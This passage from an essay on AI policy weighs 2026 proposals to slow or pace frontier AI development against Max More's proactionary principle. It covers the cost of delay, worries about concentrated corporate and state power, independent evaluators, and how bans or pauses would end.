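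The more one believes this forecast, the more one should expect to lose from a slowdown. On the person-affecting view, if AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points. Amodei thought an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, the delay is easily worthwhile, but the argument depends on how well people use the time.

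Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* likewise presents the scenario as a positive vision. This answers the charge that he is hostile to technology, but patients who would die before 2040 would not share in the later abundance. The AI Futures Project's proposal would lengthen the wait by ten years, five to ten times the delay Amodei had in mind, so it needs a correspondingly larger reduction in risk to justify it.

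The pause letter and the superintelligence statement distinguished useful tools from dangerous systems. Both said that people could go on benefiting from existing AI, and the letter promised "a long AI summer". This is the best of the answers because it reduces the loss itself. It is also close to More's preference for special-purpose AI. It works less well if the research that produces better medical tools also leads to superintelligence, because a government then can't stop one without slowing the other.

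Some people who favour rapid progress think restraint need not delay it much. Rao (2026) summed up this argument in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead to much stricter rules for the whole industry, much as a patient's death in 1999 set back gene therapy. A modest slowdown that prevents such an accident may therefore bring the benefits sooner. Max More could accept this argument if the accident is likely enough.

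The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. A signatory of the 2025 statement wrote in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. More's answer to unequal risks was compensation, which works poorly when the risk is extinction.

### Concentrated power

Amodei's plan drew a different objection from both left and right, that it would help the companies already in front. He wanted companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, which competition law may forbid without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but he didn't want the industry to police itself and noted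 that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies and perhaps open-source models. It also questions the evaluators' independence, pointing out that Anthropic would pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Accountants have the same conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. This conflict is a good reason to have somebody else choose and pay the evaluators, but not to do without them.

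In 2023, More warned of regulatory capture. Amodei replies that a law should cover every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines such a law, with independent audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on the speed of self-improvement. Amodei also opposes using federal law to stop states from setting stricter rules, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they comply with the law.

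The last point removes one of More's objections to central regulation, that an official licence could protect a company from lawsuits. It doesn't help small companies that can't afford the audits. A rule that applied only to training runs above a certain size would spare most newcomers, since few could afford a frontier run anyway.

The evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in, but found that neither company had given them an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubted that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to satisfy only the letter of the law.

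The AI Futures Project treated concentrated power as one of the main dangers. It wanted several companies in several countries to stay close in capability, with public research making it harder for anyone to pull ahead in secret. But if more companies have powerful models, there are more places where somebody can misuse one. The plan also depends on the American and Chinese governments. If they hold kill switches over each other's computers, the rest of the world has to trust them both. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) raised a similar worry about the two countries' dominance.

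Amodei's plan has its own difficulty with China, because he wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead. China's *Global Times* called his essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. President Trump opposed slowing down for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If either government believes this, it has little reason to accept a limit, and a restriction on American companies alone would mostly reduce their lead.

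But racing also concentrates power. Altman named loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as the two main dangers of AI. A company whose models improve themselves much faster than anyone else's could end up with more influence than any regulator. More's defence of competition therefore partly supports a limit on self-improvement, if the limit keeps rivals in the race.

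### Restrictions that never end

Max More wanted every decision to have a trigger for reconsidering it. Plan A has an end date, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Kokotajlo's aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. A government still worried in 2040 could extend the deal, but anyone who wanted an extension would at least have to argue for it.

The AI Futures Project also tried to make progress reversible, much as Cascio had recommended for technology in general. Destroying the computers built under the deal would undo much of the growth in computing power, but anyone who had read the published research on training better models could still use it on the remaining computers. The plan's openness therefore makes progress harder to reverse.

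The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition instead of an end date. Suppose "broad scientific consensus" means agreement by 90% of experts, and 15% of them believe nobody can ever control a superintelligence. The prohibition then lasts until some of these experts change their minds or retire, even if every safety test succeeds. The signatories didn't say who would measure the consensus or how. They could reply that a prohibition should last as long as there is serious doubt about human survival, and that the public can directly influence one of the two conditions.

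The effect of inconclusive evidence depends on how the restriction ends. Suppose a government bans large training runs in 2027, and by 2030 the evidence is still inconclusive. If the ban expires unless its supporters renew it, they have to make their case again, which is what More's burden of proof requires. If the ban continues until developers prove safety, it stays in force. The six-month pause proposed in the pause letter resembles the first kind of ban, but the fallback moratorium its signatories wanted has no expiry date.

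Amodei avoids the problem of a permanent ban by rejecting any ban. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and why he was so confident about safety. These requests are fair, because the standard Amodei wants for the industry requires more than a developer's confidence.

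Altman and Brockman accepted that the limit might be permanent. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control over humanity's future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment. They also wanted the limits to rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, which gives people a reason to review them. Max More could support such a limit only if someone had to show at each review that it was still necessary.

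Zvi suggested something much more modest after OpenAI cancelled its model. Anthropic was ahead, so he thought it could hold back its largest new models until the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another company caught up first. This pause needs no regulator, and a rival can end it at any time, possibly within weeks, before safety researchers have learned much.
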